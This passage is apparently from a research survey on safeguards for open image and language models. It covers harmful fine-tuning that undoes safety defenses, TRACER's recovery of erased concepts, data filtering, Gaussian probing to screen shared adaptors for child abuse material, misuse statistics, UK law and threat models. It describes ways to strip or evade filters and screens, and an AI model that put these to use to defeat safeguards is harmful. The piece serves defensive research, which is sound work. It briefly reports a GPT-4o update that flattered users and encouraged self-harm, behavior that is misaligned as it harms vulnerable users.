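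In tests on image models with up to 20 common objects erased, TRACER identified the exact set of erased objects for at least 94 percent of models in every setting. In a separate comparison, Deng and colleagues erased five concepts and supplied 1,000 candidate names. TRACER found all the erased concepts, while comparing images from before and after the edit found between 16 and 52 percent of them, depending on the erasure method.

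The attacker could already generate all these concepts with the original model, but TRACER also lets them learn which ones the developer wanted to hide. This could leave people who had asked to be removed worse off than if they had stayed in the model unnoticed. A developer can prevent the attack by releasing only the edited weights.

### Longer attacks on language models

Researchers have tested defenses against harmful fine-tuning much more thoroughly on language models. The October 2026 version of a study by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), *A Few Steps Further*, whose title and claims differ from the first version's, surveys fifteen such defenses. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior, and others try to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities. Several simulate an attack during training, as Patronus does:

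$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{weights after a simulated attack on } \theta$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, and $R$ penalizes whatever the simulated attacker achieves. The other designs also protect against a limited attacker. They may resist weight changes up to a certain size, scramble the model's internal signals for harmful requests, or make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behavior. Zloczower and colleagues expected these protections to fail once training moved the weights far enough.

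They tested six of the defenses on four language models. They deliberately kept the attack simple, using ordinary LoRA training on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps without adjusting it for the particular defense. They ran it at three training speeds, making 72 defended runs, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 at 21 points during training.

All 72 runs made the released model more harmful. The average increase was 0.37, and individual increases ranged from 0.02 to 0.52. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

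VAA, which trains a model to stay safe when its weights shift slightly, held up much better than the other defenses on Zephyr, keeping the model's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 at every speed. But it also made Zephyr much less capable. Before the attack, the protected model answered 42.5 percent of general test questions correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended one. On another model, Qwen3, the harmfulness score with VAA rose as high as 0.363 in the fastest run.

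An increase alone is weak evidence that a defense failed, since a rise of 0.02 may make little practical difference. The convergence on Llama 3.1 is stronger evidence. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test defenses that scramble internal signals. They cite earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and others, in which changing the random seed or the training software could overturn the original conclusions about RepNoise, a defense of that type, and TAR, which simulates attacks.

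### PATCHER's contrary evidence

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that PATCHER, a defense for language models, keeps its advantage as the attacker trains for longer. The paper argues that earlier defenses failed because they simulated attacks that were too short. PATCHER was not among the fifteen defenses in Zloczower and colleagues' survey.

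Simulating a long attack for every update would take too much computing time. PATCHER therefore simulates 300 steps of harmful training, records the total change in the weights as $\delta$, and reuses it for the next 1,000 updates. During those updates it lowers

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is small if the model gives safe answers. The first term asks the model to stay safe even after somebody adds $\delta$ to its weights. The program then simulates a new attack on the updated model, and repeats the cycle 15 times.

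A small model protected by PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18 to 27 percent of requests on three benchmarks after a 2,000-step attack that mixed harmful examples with math problems. The same model with ordinary safety training did so for 39 to 59 percent. The gap stayed about the same with more attack steps, but protection weakened when the attacker had more examples.

PATCHER's measured advantage over ordinary safety training depends heavily on which language model judges the answers. On average over the three benchmarks, the judge used for the main results rated 51 percent of answers harmful with ordinary safety training and 21 percent with PATCHER, a reduction of nearly 60 percent. When four other language models judged the same defenses, the reduction was only 22 to 27 percent.

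PATCHER also reports adaptive tests, including the failures. Switching the attacker's optimizer raised the average success rate to 44.9 percent, and one form of LoRA training raised it above 60 percent. The paper suggests simulating a wider range of attacks, which may well help, but the attacker can always look for a kind of training the developer didn't simulate.

These results can be reconciled with those of Zloczower and colleagues, because a defended model can stay safer than one with ordinary safety training and still become more harmful than it was at release. PATCHER also faced a milder attack, which trained the model on 8,000 examples, counting repeats, only a fifth of them harmful. Zloczower and colleagues' attack used 27,000, all harmful. Running that attack on PATCHER would show whether its advantage lasts.

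### What may be different for images

The basic asymmetry is the same for image models, but some details of the language-model results may not carry over. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model becomes harmful and also stays generally capable, so a defense can succeed by destroying the model's general abilities. Someone who wants one kind of forbidden picture may not care whether the model can still draw other things, so such a defense would have to ruin the forbidden pictures themselves.

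An attacker may also need fewer examples to fine-tune an image generator than a language model. Li, Xiong and colleagues needed only four photographs to fine-tune a model on a particular dog, and Pham and colleagues recovered painting styles with six pictures. A defense that withstands thousands of examples of varied harmful text might fail quickly against an attacker who needs a single face or style. But Patronus can make an image generator's decoder return a blank image, and a language model has no separate decoder to protect in this way.

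Not all attackers have to do the training themselves, either. One person can fine-tune a model and share the result as a LoRA adapter, so even a defense that takes a lot of training to break is less of an obstacle.

### Leaving the concept out of the training data

Developers can also remove unwanted pictures before training. Harmless fine-tuning cannot bring back a concept the model never learned, and the model has no erasure to undo or edit for TRACER to read. If the developer never trained an unfiltered version, an attacker also has no original weights to restore.

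The Patronus tests give some indirect evidence on how well this works, because they included Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of its training data. The table shows how often prompts produced an unsafe picture in at least one of five tries, as judged by four people.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2.1, filtered data (%) |
|---|---|---|
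| I2P, sexual prompts | 40 | 32 |
| SneakyPrompt | 47 | 15 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 85 | 21 |

The large drops in the last two rows may come from a change of text encoder between the two versions of Stable Diffusion rather than from filtering, since prompts optimized for one encoder may not work on the other. On I2P prompts, which come from ordinary users and don't depend on a particular encoder in the same way, the rate fell by only eight points. Evidently the filters missed a lot, or the model could assemble nudity from the pictures that remained. Filtering did not noticeably affect everyday pictures, at least on the standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones.

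Better filtering of training data would probably give more protection. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 models did well in outside tests, but those tests didn't separate the effects of data filtering and later safety training.

Fine-tuning can add back a concept that was filtered out of a model's training data, since people routinely use it to add new subjects. How much training this takes should depend on what the model can already draw. Suppose a company removes every picture of a dragon from its training data but keeps lizards, bats and fire. An attacker with a few dozen pictures of dragons would mostly need to train the model to combine familiar parts. Removing the lizards and bats as well would make this harder, but it would also make the model worse at drawing those animals. The same trade-off applies to nudity, because a useful model has to be able to draw human bodies.

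Leaving a concept out of the training data seems to make a difference, since embedding inversion worked less well in Pham and colleagues' controls when the model had been trained on few or no examples of the concept. However, inversion changes only one vector, while fine-tuning can change the whole network. A direct test would fine-tune a model trained on filtered data and a similar model with the concept erased, then compare how many images and steps each needs to generate the concept reliably.

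Filtering training data costs more than erasure because the developer has to do it before training or retrain the model from scratch. It also doesn't affect models trained on unfiltered data that people have already downloaded. Someone who wants forbidden pictures can use one of those, so filtering a new model's data helps mainly to the extent that the new model is better than the old ones.

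## Screening modified models on sharing platforms

However carefully a company prepares an image model for release, other people will fine-tune copies and share them, often through websites that host modified models. These websites can inspect a file before offering it for download. The inspection runs on the website's own servers, so an uploader can't delete it the way a private user can delete Stable Diffusion's safety checker. But a website cannot lawfully test whether a model produces child sexual abuse material by generating images with it. Gaussian probing, a method from April 2026, tries to classify modified models without generating any images.

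### What the misuse figures count

In the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, a research review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) agree with Casper and colleagues that modified open-weight models are the most common tools for making AI-generated abuse material. They give no percentage, and the two statements are not independent because Stephen Casper also helped write the update.

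Two organizations publish regular counts. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports from companies and the public in the United States and beyond. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. The table combines figures from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The newest count comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

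| Organization | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | 2025 | Over 400,000 | Reports with any link to generative AI |
| NCMEC | 2025 | Over 7,000 | Reports of users generating or possessing AI abuse material |
| NCMEC | 2023 to 2025 | Over 158,000 | Reported images and videos that staff classified as AI-generated |
| NCMEC | 2024 and 2025 | Over 275 | Identified direct victims |
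| IWF | 2025 | 491 | Reports containing realistic AI abuse material |
| IWF | 2025 | 8,029 | Realistic AI-generated images and videos |
| IWF | First half of 2026 | 6,310 | AI-generated images |

NCMEC's largest figure, 400,000 reports, is the easiest to misread. Over 145,000 of them concern people who used AI on an existing abuse file without a text prompt, and over 12,000 concern abuse material that companies found in training data. About half the reports lack information on how AI was involved. An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* put the 2025 total at 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained nothing that investigators could act on.

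AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Some of this growth surely reflects more abuse, but some may come from companies looking harder or reporting differently. Companies are still poor at recognizing AI-generated files. They labeled only about 11,000 as such over three years in which NCMEC's staff identified 158,000. Only about 2 percent of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025 were AI-related (total from NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, 2026).

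None of these figures measures how much of the abuse involves open models. When people run a model at home, no company has a record of the pictures until they reach a service that checks for them, so the reports probably undercount these users.

The growth in the IWF's figures depends heavily on what is counted. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) says that reports of realistic AI material rose by 154 percent in 2025, while the number of images and videos identified rose by only 14 percent. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,500. The 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 are 40 percent more than in all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year.

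The number of images also doesn't show how many children or offenders are involved. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. Reports from children are closer to a count of victims. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a removal service received 420 reports from children who believed somebody had faked or altered a picture of them to look explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

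### Why shared adaptors matter

Most people who customize an image model use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the trainer chooses. For a $1{,}280 \times 1{,}280$ matrix, a full update has about 1.6 million numbers, while a rank-16 update has 40,960, or 2.5 percent as many. The trainer saves these small matrices as an adaptor, which anyone with the same base model can load.

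One person therefore does the training, and thousands of others can use the result without any pictures, skill or computing time for training.

Nearly everyone benefits from this arrangement. People share adaptors for painting styles, clothes and cartoon characters, and the platform CivitAI has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs trained in a single month. Offenders also share adaptors. A British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes people who adapt ordinary models to produce abuse material, sometimes of a specific child, and sell the adapted models to other offenders at a significant profit. The IWF found one anonymous web page linking to models that depict 128 different named victims.

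Platforms have had few ways to catch harmful models before others download them. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation without Generation* how CivitAI applies a form of concept erasure to the image generator on its own website. However, it depends on users and outside organizations to report harmful models among its uploads. Uploaders label their own files as suitable or unsuitable for general audiences, and the labels are often wrong.

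### The law on testing for abuse material

In the United States and several other countries, testers cannot lawfully check whether an adaptor produces abuse material by loading it, entering prompts and looking at the pictures, because even a failed attempt to generate such material is illegal, whatever the tester's purpose. An earlier auditing method, PAIA, avoids generating images but needs a few example pictures of the target concept, which testers cannot lawfully use when that concept is abuse material.

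British companies have been in a similar position. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords opposition that the law either blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce such material or exposed them to significant legal risk for doing so (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

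The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, addresses both the models and the testing. British law already banned AI-generated abuse images but not models adapted to make them. The Act makes it a crime to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a model, punishable by up to five years in prison. According to the government's factsheet, the offense targets people who optimize models for abuse, not AI developers in general.

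The Act also provides for a "technology testing defence", which researchers can't use without authorization. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the government must first make regulations, which Parliament has to approve in draft. A minister can then authorize particular people or organizations to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The regulations may attach conditions and fees, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw an authorization, and make a breach of the conditions punishable by a fine. The defense also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

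It is unclear whether the government had made these regulations by late 2026. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still includes some provisions that are not in force. Until the regulations exist, the defense does not protect a British company that tests its own model. An authorization would not protect anyone from prosecution in another country.

The new offense also complicates screening, because a classifier has to be trained on known examples, and possessing one of these adaptors without an exemption is a crime.

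### How Gaussian probing works

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn classify an adaptor by how it changes the base model's internal activations. Their program loads the adaptor, draws random noise and runs the usual denoising steps without a text prompt, recording the activations in selected layers at each step. It never runs the decoder, so it produces no image.

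Let $\Delta$ be the adaptor's weight changes, $\nu_j$ the $j$-th sample of noise, and $H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$ the recorded activations at step $t$. In its simplest form, the method averages them over $T$ steps and $m$ noise samples:

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)\right], \qquad \nu_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The result is a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the adaptor's rank. A linear classifier trained on labeled adaptors then assigns the adaptor to a class.

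Suppose a platform wants to find dragon adaptors. For each of two noise samples, it records two activations at each of two steps. With one uploaded adaptor, the first sample gives (0.2, 0.9) and (0.4, 1.1), which average to (0.3, 1.0). The second gives (0.1, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.9), which average to (0.2, 0.8). The feature $\Phi$ is the average of these two results, (0.25, 0.9). For a castle adaptor, $\Phi$ is (0.3, 0.2). If the classifier has learned to flag adaptors whose second number exceeds the first by more than 0.3, it flags the first adaptor and passes the castle adaptor, without the platform having to generate a picture of a dragon.

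It may seem surprising that noise without a prompt reveals anything about dragons. For small weight changes, the effect on the activations is roughly linear:

$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu) - H^{(t)}(0;\nu) \approx J_t\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$ lists the weight changes in a single column, and the matrix $J_t$ describes how strongly each activation depends on each weight. Weight changes that barely affect the network's computation therefore have little effect on $\Phi$. A classifier that takes the weights directly as input treats those changes the same as any others, so it can pick up accidental traces of how the adaptor was trained. Only experiments can show whether harmful and harmless adaptors produce different activations, because the formula doesn't guarantee it.

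The method takes a fair amount of computing. With 512 noise samples and 30 steps, screening one adaptor takes 15,360 runs of the denoising network, about as many as generating 150 ordinary pictures with guidance at 50 steps each. However, a platform can run the samples in parallel and needs to screen each file only once.

### A thousand adaptors per class

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on legal material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, after removing anything that Thorn's software flagged as possible child abuse. They randomly varied the rank, learning rate, number of pictures and other settings so that a classifier could not use those settings to tell the two classes apart. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL 1.0, and FLUX.1-dev, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters.

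Gaussian probing and a classifier that used a compressed copy of the raw weights were both nearly perfect in a standard test, where the training and test sets both included adaptors from every picture collection. Both methods still did well in a harder test that held out one ordinary and one adult collection from training. In that test, the raw-weight classifier did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and probing did better on SDXL.

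The researchers suspected that the raw-weight classifier was recognizing particular collections of pictures instead of sexual content. To check, they tested whether each method could distinguish adaptors trained on two different collections of the same kind, such as two sets of ordinary photographs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the raw-weight classifier could, but probing performed close to chance. Probing still separated ordinary from adult adaptors, so it was apparently responding to the content. On SDXL, probing seems to have used both the content and the particular collection.

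This supports the claim that probing measures something more relevant than raw weights do. It doesn't show that probing is more accurate on unfamiliar adaptors, because probing was less accurate on them for two of the three models.

### Adaptors from public platforms

The main test used about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from CivitAI, along with adaptors specialized for child sexual abuse material. Authorized organizations held the illegal adaptors throughout, and the researchers neither possessed nor trained any.

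The table shows the results. The last column, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the highest true miss rate that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of catching every adaptor in the sample, assuming the adaptors were independent.

| Base model | Abuse adaptors | Caught (%) | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged (%) | Noise samples | Miss rate still plausible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
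| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100 | Under 1 | 512 | 15 |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 100 | Under 1 | 512 | 8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100 | 4.21 | 4 | 4 |

Detection using raw weights did much worse with so few examples. It scored between 0.68 and 0.87 at telling abuse adaptors from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Catching all 126 abuse adaptors is impressive, but the samples are small and the adaptors may not be independent. Several adaptors by the same person could resemble one another, and a classifier trained on some would easily find the rest. Outsiders cannot check this because Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold the adaptors' sources to avoid helping anyone find them. They describe the results as evidence that the classes are separable in these data and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

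The screen also flagged roughly 2 to 4 percent of the adult adaptors as abuse adaptors. Some of these flags may be correct, because a CivitAI user could have trained an adaptor partly on abuse material without anyone noticing.

False alarms matter more on a real platform, where abuse adaptors are presumably a tiny share of uploads. If a share $\pi$ of uploads is harmful, the screen catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

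$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a platform receives 200,000 adaptors a month and 20 of them are harmful. A screen that catches every harmful one and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others produces 20 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. If it wrongly flagged 4.21 percent, the rate for FLUX.1-dev, it would produce about 8,400 false alarms.

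Moderators could not settle these cases by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on the file's description, its sample images, the uploader's history or help from an authorized organization. A platform could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the published results don't show how many abuse adaptors it would then miss. Reviewing 2,000 files would still be far easier than reviewing 200,000.

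### An uploader who knows about the screen

Suriyakumar and colleagues considered uploaders who try to evade screening. On CivitAI, adult SDXL adaptors had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for ordinary ones, and somewhat higher learning rates in training. A classifier that used only the size of the weight changes in each layer did about as well as one that used the raw weights, so the raw-weight classifier probably relied on size.

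To test this weakness, the researchers trained both methods on unmodified adaptors, then rescaled the test adaptors so the weight changes in every layer had the same overall size. The score for raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, and false alarms increased. Gaussian probing's score rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

The result is a good reason to prefer probing to raw weights, but weak evidence of how well probing works against an uploader who knows that a platform uses it. The researchers chose rescaling because it removes the information the raw-weight classifier depended on. Against Gaussian probing, rescaling was closer to a static attack, much like the reused prompts in tests of steering methods. The paper reports no attack optimized against the probing classifier.

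The rescaling test also covered less than the method is meant to screen. It compared ordinary and adult adaptors on SDXL only, leaving out abuse adaptors and the other two base models. The paper states that rescaling preserves an adaptor's effect, but it does not report checking the images that the rescaled adult adaptors produced. Multiplying the changes in different layers by different amounts would normally alter that effect.

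The method is meant to detect whether somebody trained a single adaptor directly on a forbidden kind of picture. The paper does not cover combined or merged adaptors. The method examines each upload separately, so a clean result applies only to that file on its base model. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities can arise in other ways, but consider direct training the easiest part of the problem for a platform to screen for. They leave open whether a similar method could assess a complete pretrained model.

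Even a screen that no uploader could fool would work only on platforms that use it. Adaptors are small enough to send privately, and the page that hosted models of 128 victims would not have volunteered to screen them. Screening can still make such files much harder to find on large public websites, where they would reach the most people.

Outside researchers will struggle to test the screen properly. They cannot lawfully obtain the abuse adaptors without authorization, and Suriyakumar and colleagues plan to delete their adult pictures and adaptors when the paper is published. Someone could train new adaptors on legal material and use them to attack the screen, but the results might not carry over to abuse material. Suriyakumar's team asks anyone who finds a weakness to report it to them privately and publish it only after every organization using the method has installed a fix. This request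 is reasonable given the screen's purpose, but it means that a lack of published attacks in the next few years will be weak evidence that the method is robust.

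## What a threat model for open image models must state

The attackers in these tests differed in what they knew about a defense, which parts of the system they could touch, and what resources they had. SafeGuider's attacker knew exactly how the filter worked but had to find words that someone could type. Pham and colleagues' attacker could feed any embedding into an erased model but couldn't change its weights. Someone who installs a shared adaptor may get past most defenses without knowing anything about them. A low attack success rate is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know which kind of attacker was tested.

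### Which attackers each defense has faced

In the table, "held" means adaptive attacks rarely succeeded, and "failed" means some attack often succeeded. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed so far clearly reports an adaptive attack at that level of access. "Removable" means an attacker with a copy of the model can delete the defense, so testing it would be meaningless.

| Defense | Query access | White-box access | Tampering access |
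|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists and most text classifiers | Failed | Failed | Removable |
| SafeGuider | Untested | Held in its developers' test | Removable |
| PromptSafe | Untested | Partly failed | Removable |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Failed | Failed | Removable |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, negative prompts | Failed | Failed | Removable |
| AEGIS | Untested | Held in its developers' test | Removable |
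| SAeUron | Untested | Failed for objects, though the scoring is disputed | Removable |
| ActErase, DTVI, Introspective Attention Modulation | Untested | Untested | Removable |
| Median smoothing | Untested | Untested beyond small changes | Removable |
| ESD, UCE | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| STEREO, AdvUnlearn | Held against searches for prompts | Failed | Failed |
| VisualErase | Held in its developers' test | Held in its developers' test | Untested |
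| Patronus | Untested | Untested | Held for up to 500 training steps, but removable if the original parts are public |
| FLUX.2's filtered data and safety training | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Gaussian probing on a platform | Untested | Untested | Out of reach on the platform's server |

A failure carries over to every higher level of access, so STEREO and AdvUnlearn fail under tampering access even without a fine-tuning test.

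A defense claimed to be robust to white-box attacks must also resist query attacks, as Carlini reminded Sabre's developers, but not every white-box test includes them. Qi and colleagues relied on a gradient search against SafeGuider, so its query cell is marked "untested".

Every report that a defense held comes from its own developers or, for STEREO and AdvUnlearn, from the developers of a competing defense. The attack budgets behind these results also vary. Patronus held for a stated number of training steps, while SafeGuider's developers give no search budget. Many of the successful attacks needed only a couple of dozen queries, 12 minutes of computing, or 1,000 optimization steps on one graphics processor.

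A threat model must do more than list the attacks used to test a defense. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer steering method and reports fewer harmful pictures against five existing families of attack, including SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion. Readers need to know whether the attackers optimized their prompts with the defense running to interpret this result. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, makes reporting this a formal rule for the studies it classifies.

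### The items a threat model needs

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which works well for a classifier on a company's server. A threat model for a released image model must cover more, because one attacker can share a modification with thousands of people and the developer cannot take the model back.

A threat model must define the harm specifically enough for a tester to recognize it. "Unsafe images" could mean gore or a fake nude of a classmate. The fake nude involves both nudity and a recognizable person, so a tester can't determine whether an attack succeeded with a nudity detector alone. According to Black Forest Labs, the people judging images in the outside tests of FLUX.2 considered both whether someone was undressed and whether that person was still identifiable.

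A threat model must also state the baseline against which it measures a harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step framework for assessing how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with Photoshop, face-swapping programs or a closed model. The steps are to identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses, show what the open model adds, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties. The paper found that six of seven published studies of misuse did not complete all the steps.

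An attacker's skill is separate from their knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sets a minimum for knowledge, where the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. Skill is harder to specify. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from industry case studies that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. A person who installs a ready-made file needs neither skill nor knowledge, because whoever made the file supplied both.

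Labels such as "white-box" don't describe access precisely enough. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose white-box attacker has the training data and another whose white-box attacker doesn't. For an open model, the threat model should specify, for each component, whether an attacker can download the original. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) does this. It explicitly assumes that nobody can get unprotected versions of the components its defense modifies, an assumption Patronus also has to make.

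The attacker's budget should include people's time as well as queries and computing. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit. Measured by queries alone, that team would appear to have used few resources. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers studying tampering variously count tokens, training steps, computing and effort, so their results are hard to compare.

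These costs may fall on only one person, so the threat model should also say whether others can reuse a modification.

The picture quality an attacker needs depends on the harm. A forged news photograph has to look real, but a picture meant to humiliate someone only has to be recognizable. Suppose a detector finds the forbidden content in 60 of 100 pictures, and only 15 of those 60 look convincing. The attack success rate is then 60 percent for the harasser and 15 percent for the forger.

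Finally, a threat model should say what the developer can still change after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download its weights. A developer of open image models can only improve the next version and ask websites to remove harmful copies.

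### One model and three people

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies an attack for security reasons to give at least one realistic example. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev] is a suitable example because its documentation is fairly detailed. The harm here is a sexual picture of an identifiable adult who did not consent. The baseline is what people can already make with older open models.

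| Item | Uses the default software | Installs someone else's modification | Trains a modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and knowledge | Can write prompts and upload pictures | Can follow installation instructions | Can follow a tutorial, and may read research on the defense |
| Access used | Inputs and outputs | Tampering, through a file somebody else made | Tampering |
| Budget | An evening of attempts | Minutes to install, then unlimited attempts | Perhaps 20 pictures, a good graphics card and a few hours |
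| Reuse by others | Can share a prompt | Can share the file | Can publish the file to thousands of people |
| Quality needed | A recognizable person | A recognizable person | A recognizable person, reliably enough that others want the file |
| What the company can still change | Filters and training in later versions | Can ask platforms to remove the file | Can ask platforms to remove uploads, but cannot stop private training |
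| Defenses that matter most | Bundled filters, safety training, filtered data | Platform screening and removal | Filtered data, resistance to fine-tuning, account bans and the law |

All three people have the weights on their computers, so all three have tampering access, but the default user doesn't use it. The bundled filters are worth having for this user, provided they run. Black Forest Labs includes filters in its repository, but people can run FLUX.2 [dev] through other programs, such as ComfyUI, so the threat model has to name the program it treats as the default.

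The default user can also do more with FLUX.2 than with earlier models. Black Forest Labs advertises that it can follow pictures of a character, object or style without fine-tuning. Older models usually needed a specially trained adaptor to depict a private person, but FLUX.2 accepts a photograph. This makes the safety training much more important, and Black Forest Labs sensibly had outside testers try uploaded pictures as well as prompts.

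Filters do little against people who install modifications to make forbidden pictures, because these people can choose software without filters. The adapter they install may also undo the model's safety training. The best place to stop them is the website where they look for the file. Default filters do help people who install a modification with no harmful intent. *SPQR* (2025) uses the term "unintentional attacker" for somebody who fine-tunes a model on harmless pictures, such as watercolors, and weakens its safety training by accident. A person who installs the resulting style may then get nudity without asking for it.

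People who train their own modifications are the hardest to stop. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) concludes from model descriptions and online tutorials that training an adaptor to generate images of one person can take as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Those figures are for older models, and training an adaptor for FLUX.2 [dev] probably takes longer because the model is much larger. The outside tests of FLUX.2 did not cover fine-tuning, so Black Forest Labs could run its own test by fine-tuning the model on legal material and publishing how many pictures, training steps and dollars it took to undo the safeguards.

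There are fewer of these trainers than the number of files suggests. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models of real people on CivitAI by the end of 2024, uploaded by 2,804 accounts. Half of those accounts had uploaded only one model each, so the other 1,400 or so had uploaded about 96 percent of the files. This makes banning accounts look more promising, but banning only the busiest uploader would have achieved little, since that account's 975 files were less than 3 percent of the total.

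### Whether delay counts as protection

Carlini and colleagues judge a defense by the strongest attack within its threat model, even for a system that nobody is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the failure, but a strong attacker searches for it. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for testing against attackers who are unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they later asked researchers not to cite the study in support of such tests.

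Apruzzese and colleagues focus more on what attacks cost. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, can stop most attacks. Decades-old tricks still get phishing pages past a commercial detector. People don't launch attacks that cost more than they are worth, so Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common. They found no evidence of real attackers using gradients, but concede they can't prove it never happens.

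Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. Carlini and colleagues ask whether a claim of robustness is true, while Apruzzese and colleagues ask how much misuse a defense prevents. A defense can fail against the strongest attacker and still stop thousands of others. But the cost argument doesn't justify testing on a list of old prompts. One simple tactic real attackers use is to reword a request until it works. This is an adaptive attack, and it has beaten image filters and chatbots.

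### Sharing and private attempts

Defenses that only delay attackers are much less useful for open models, because one attacker can share a workaround with the rest. Suppose 10,000 people want a certain kind of forbidden picture. Of these, 9,900 would give up after an hour and 99 after a day, but one would keep going for a month. A defense that takes a week to break stops everyone except that one person. If that person then publishes the workaround as a file that takes ten minutes to install, the other 9,999 can get past the defense too.

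The same thing shows up in the average cost. If making a modification takes $F$ hours, $n$ people use it and each spends $m$ hours finding and installing it, the cost per user is

$$\frac{F}{n} + m$$

The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had been downloaded almost 15 million times, or about 430 times each. Spread over 430 downloads, 15 minutes of training comes to about two seconds per download. A defense that made training a hundred times slower would raise this to about three and a half minutes. (Downloads aren't the same as people, and popular files pull up the average.)

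Developers can mainly affect $F$, while platforms can affect $m$. In the example, if websites keep deleting the file so that finding a copy takes two hours, the 9,900 people give up again. Kapoor and colleagues similarly consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of base models, many of which run on a phone or laptop, but feasible and warranted to crack down on models tailored to make sexual images of real people.

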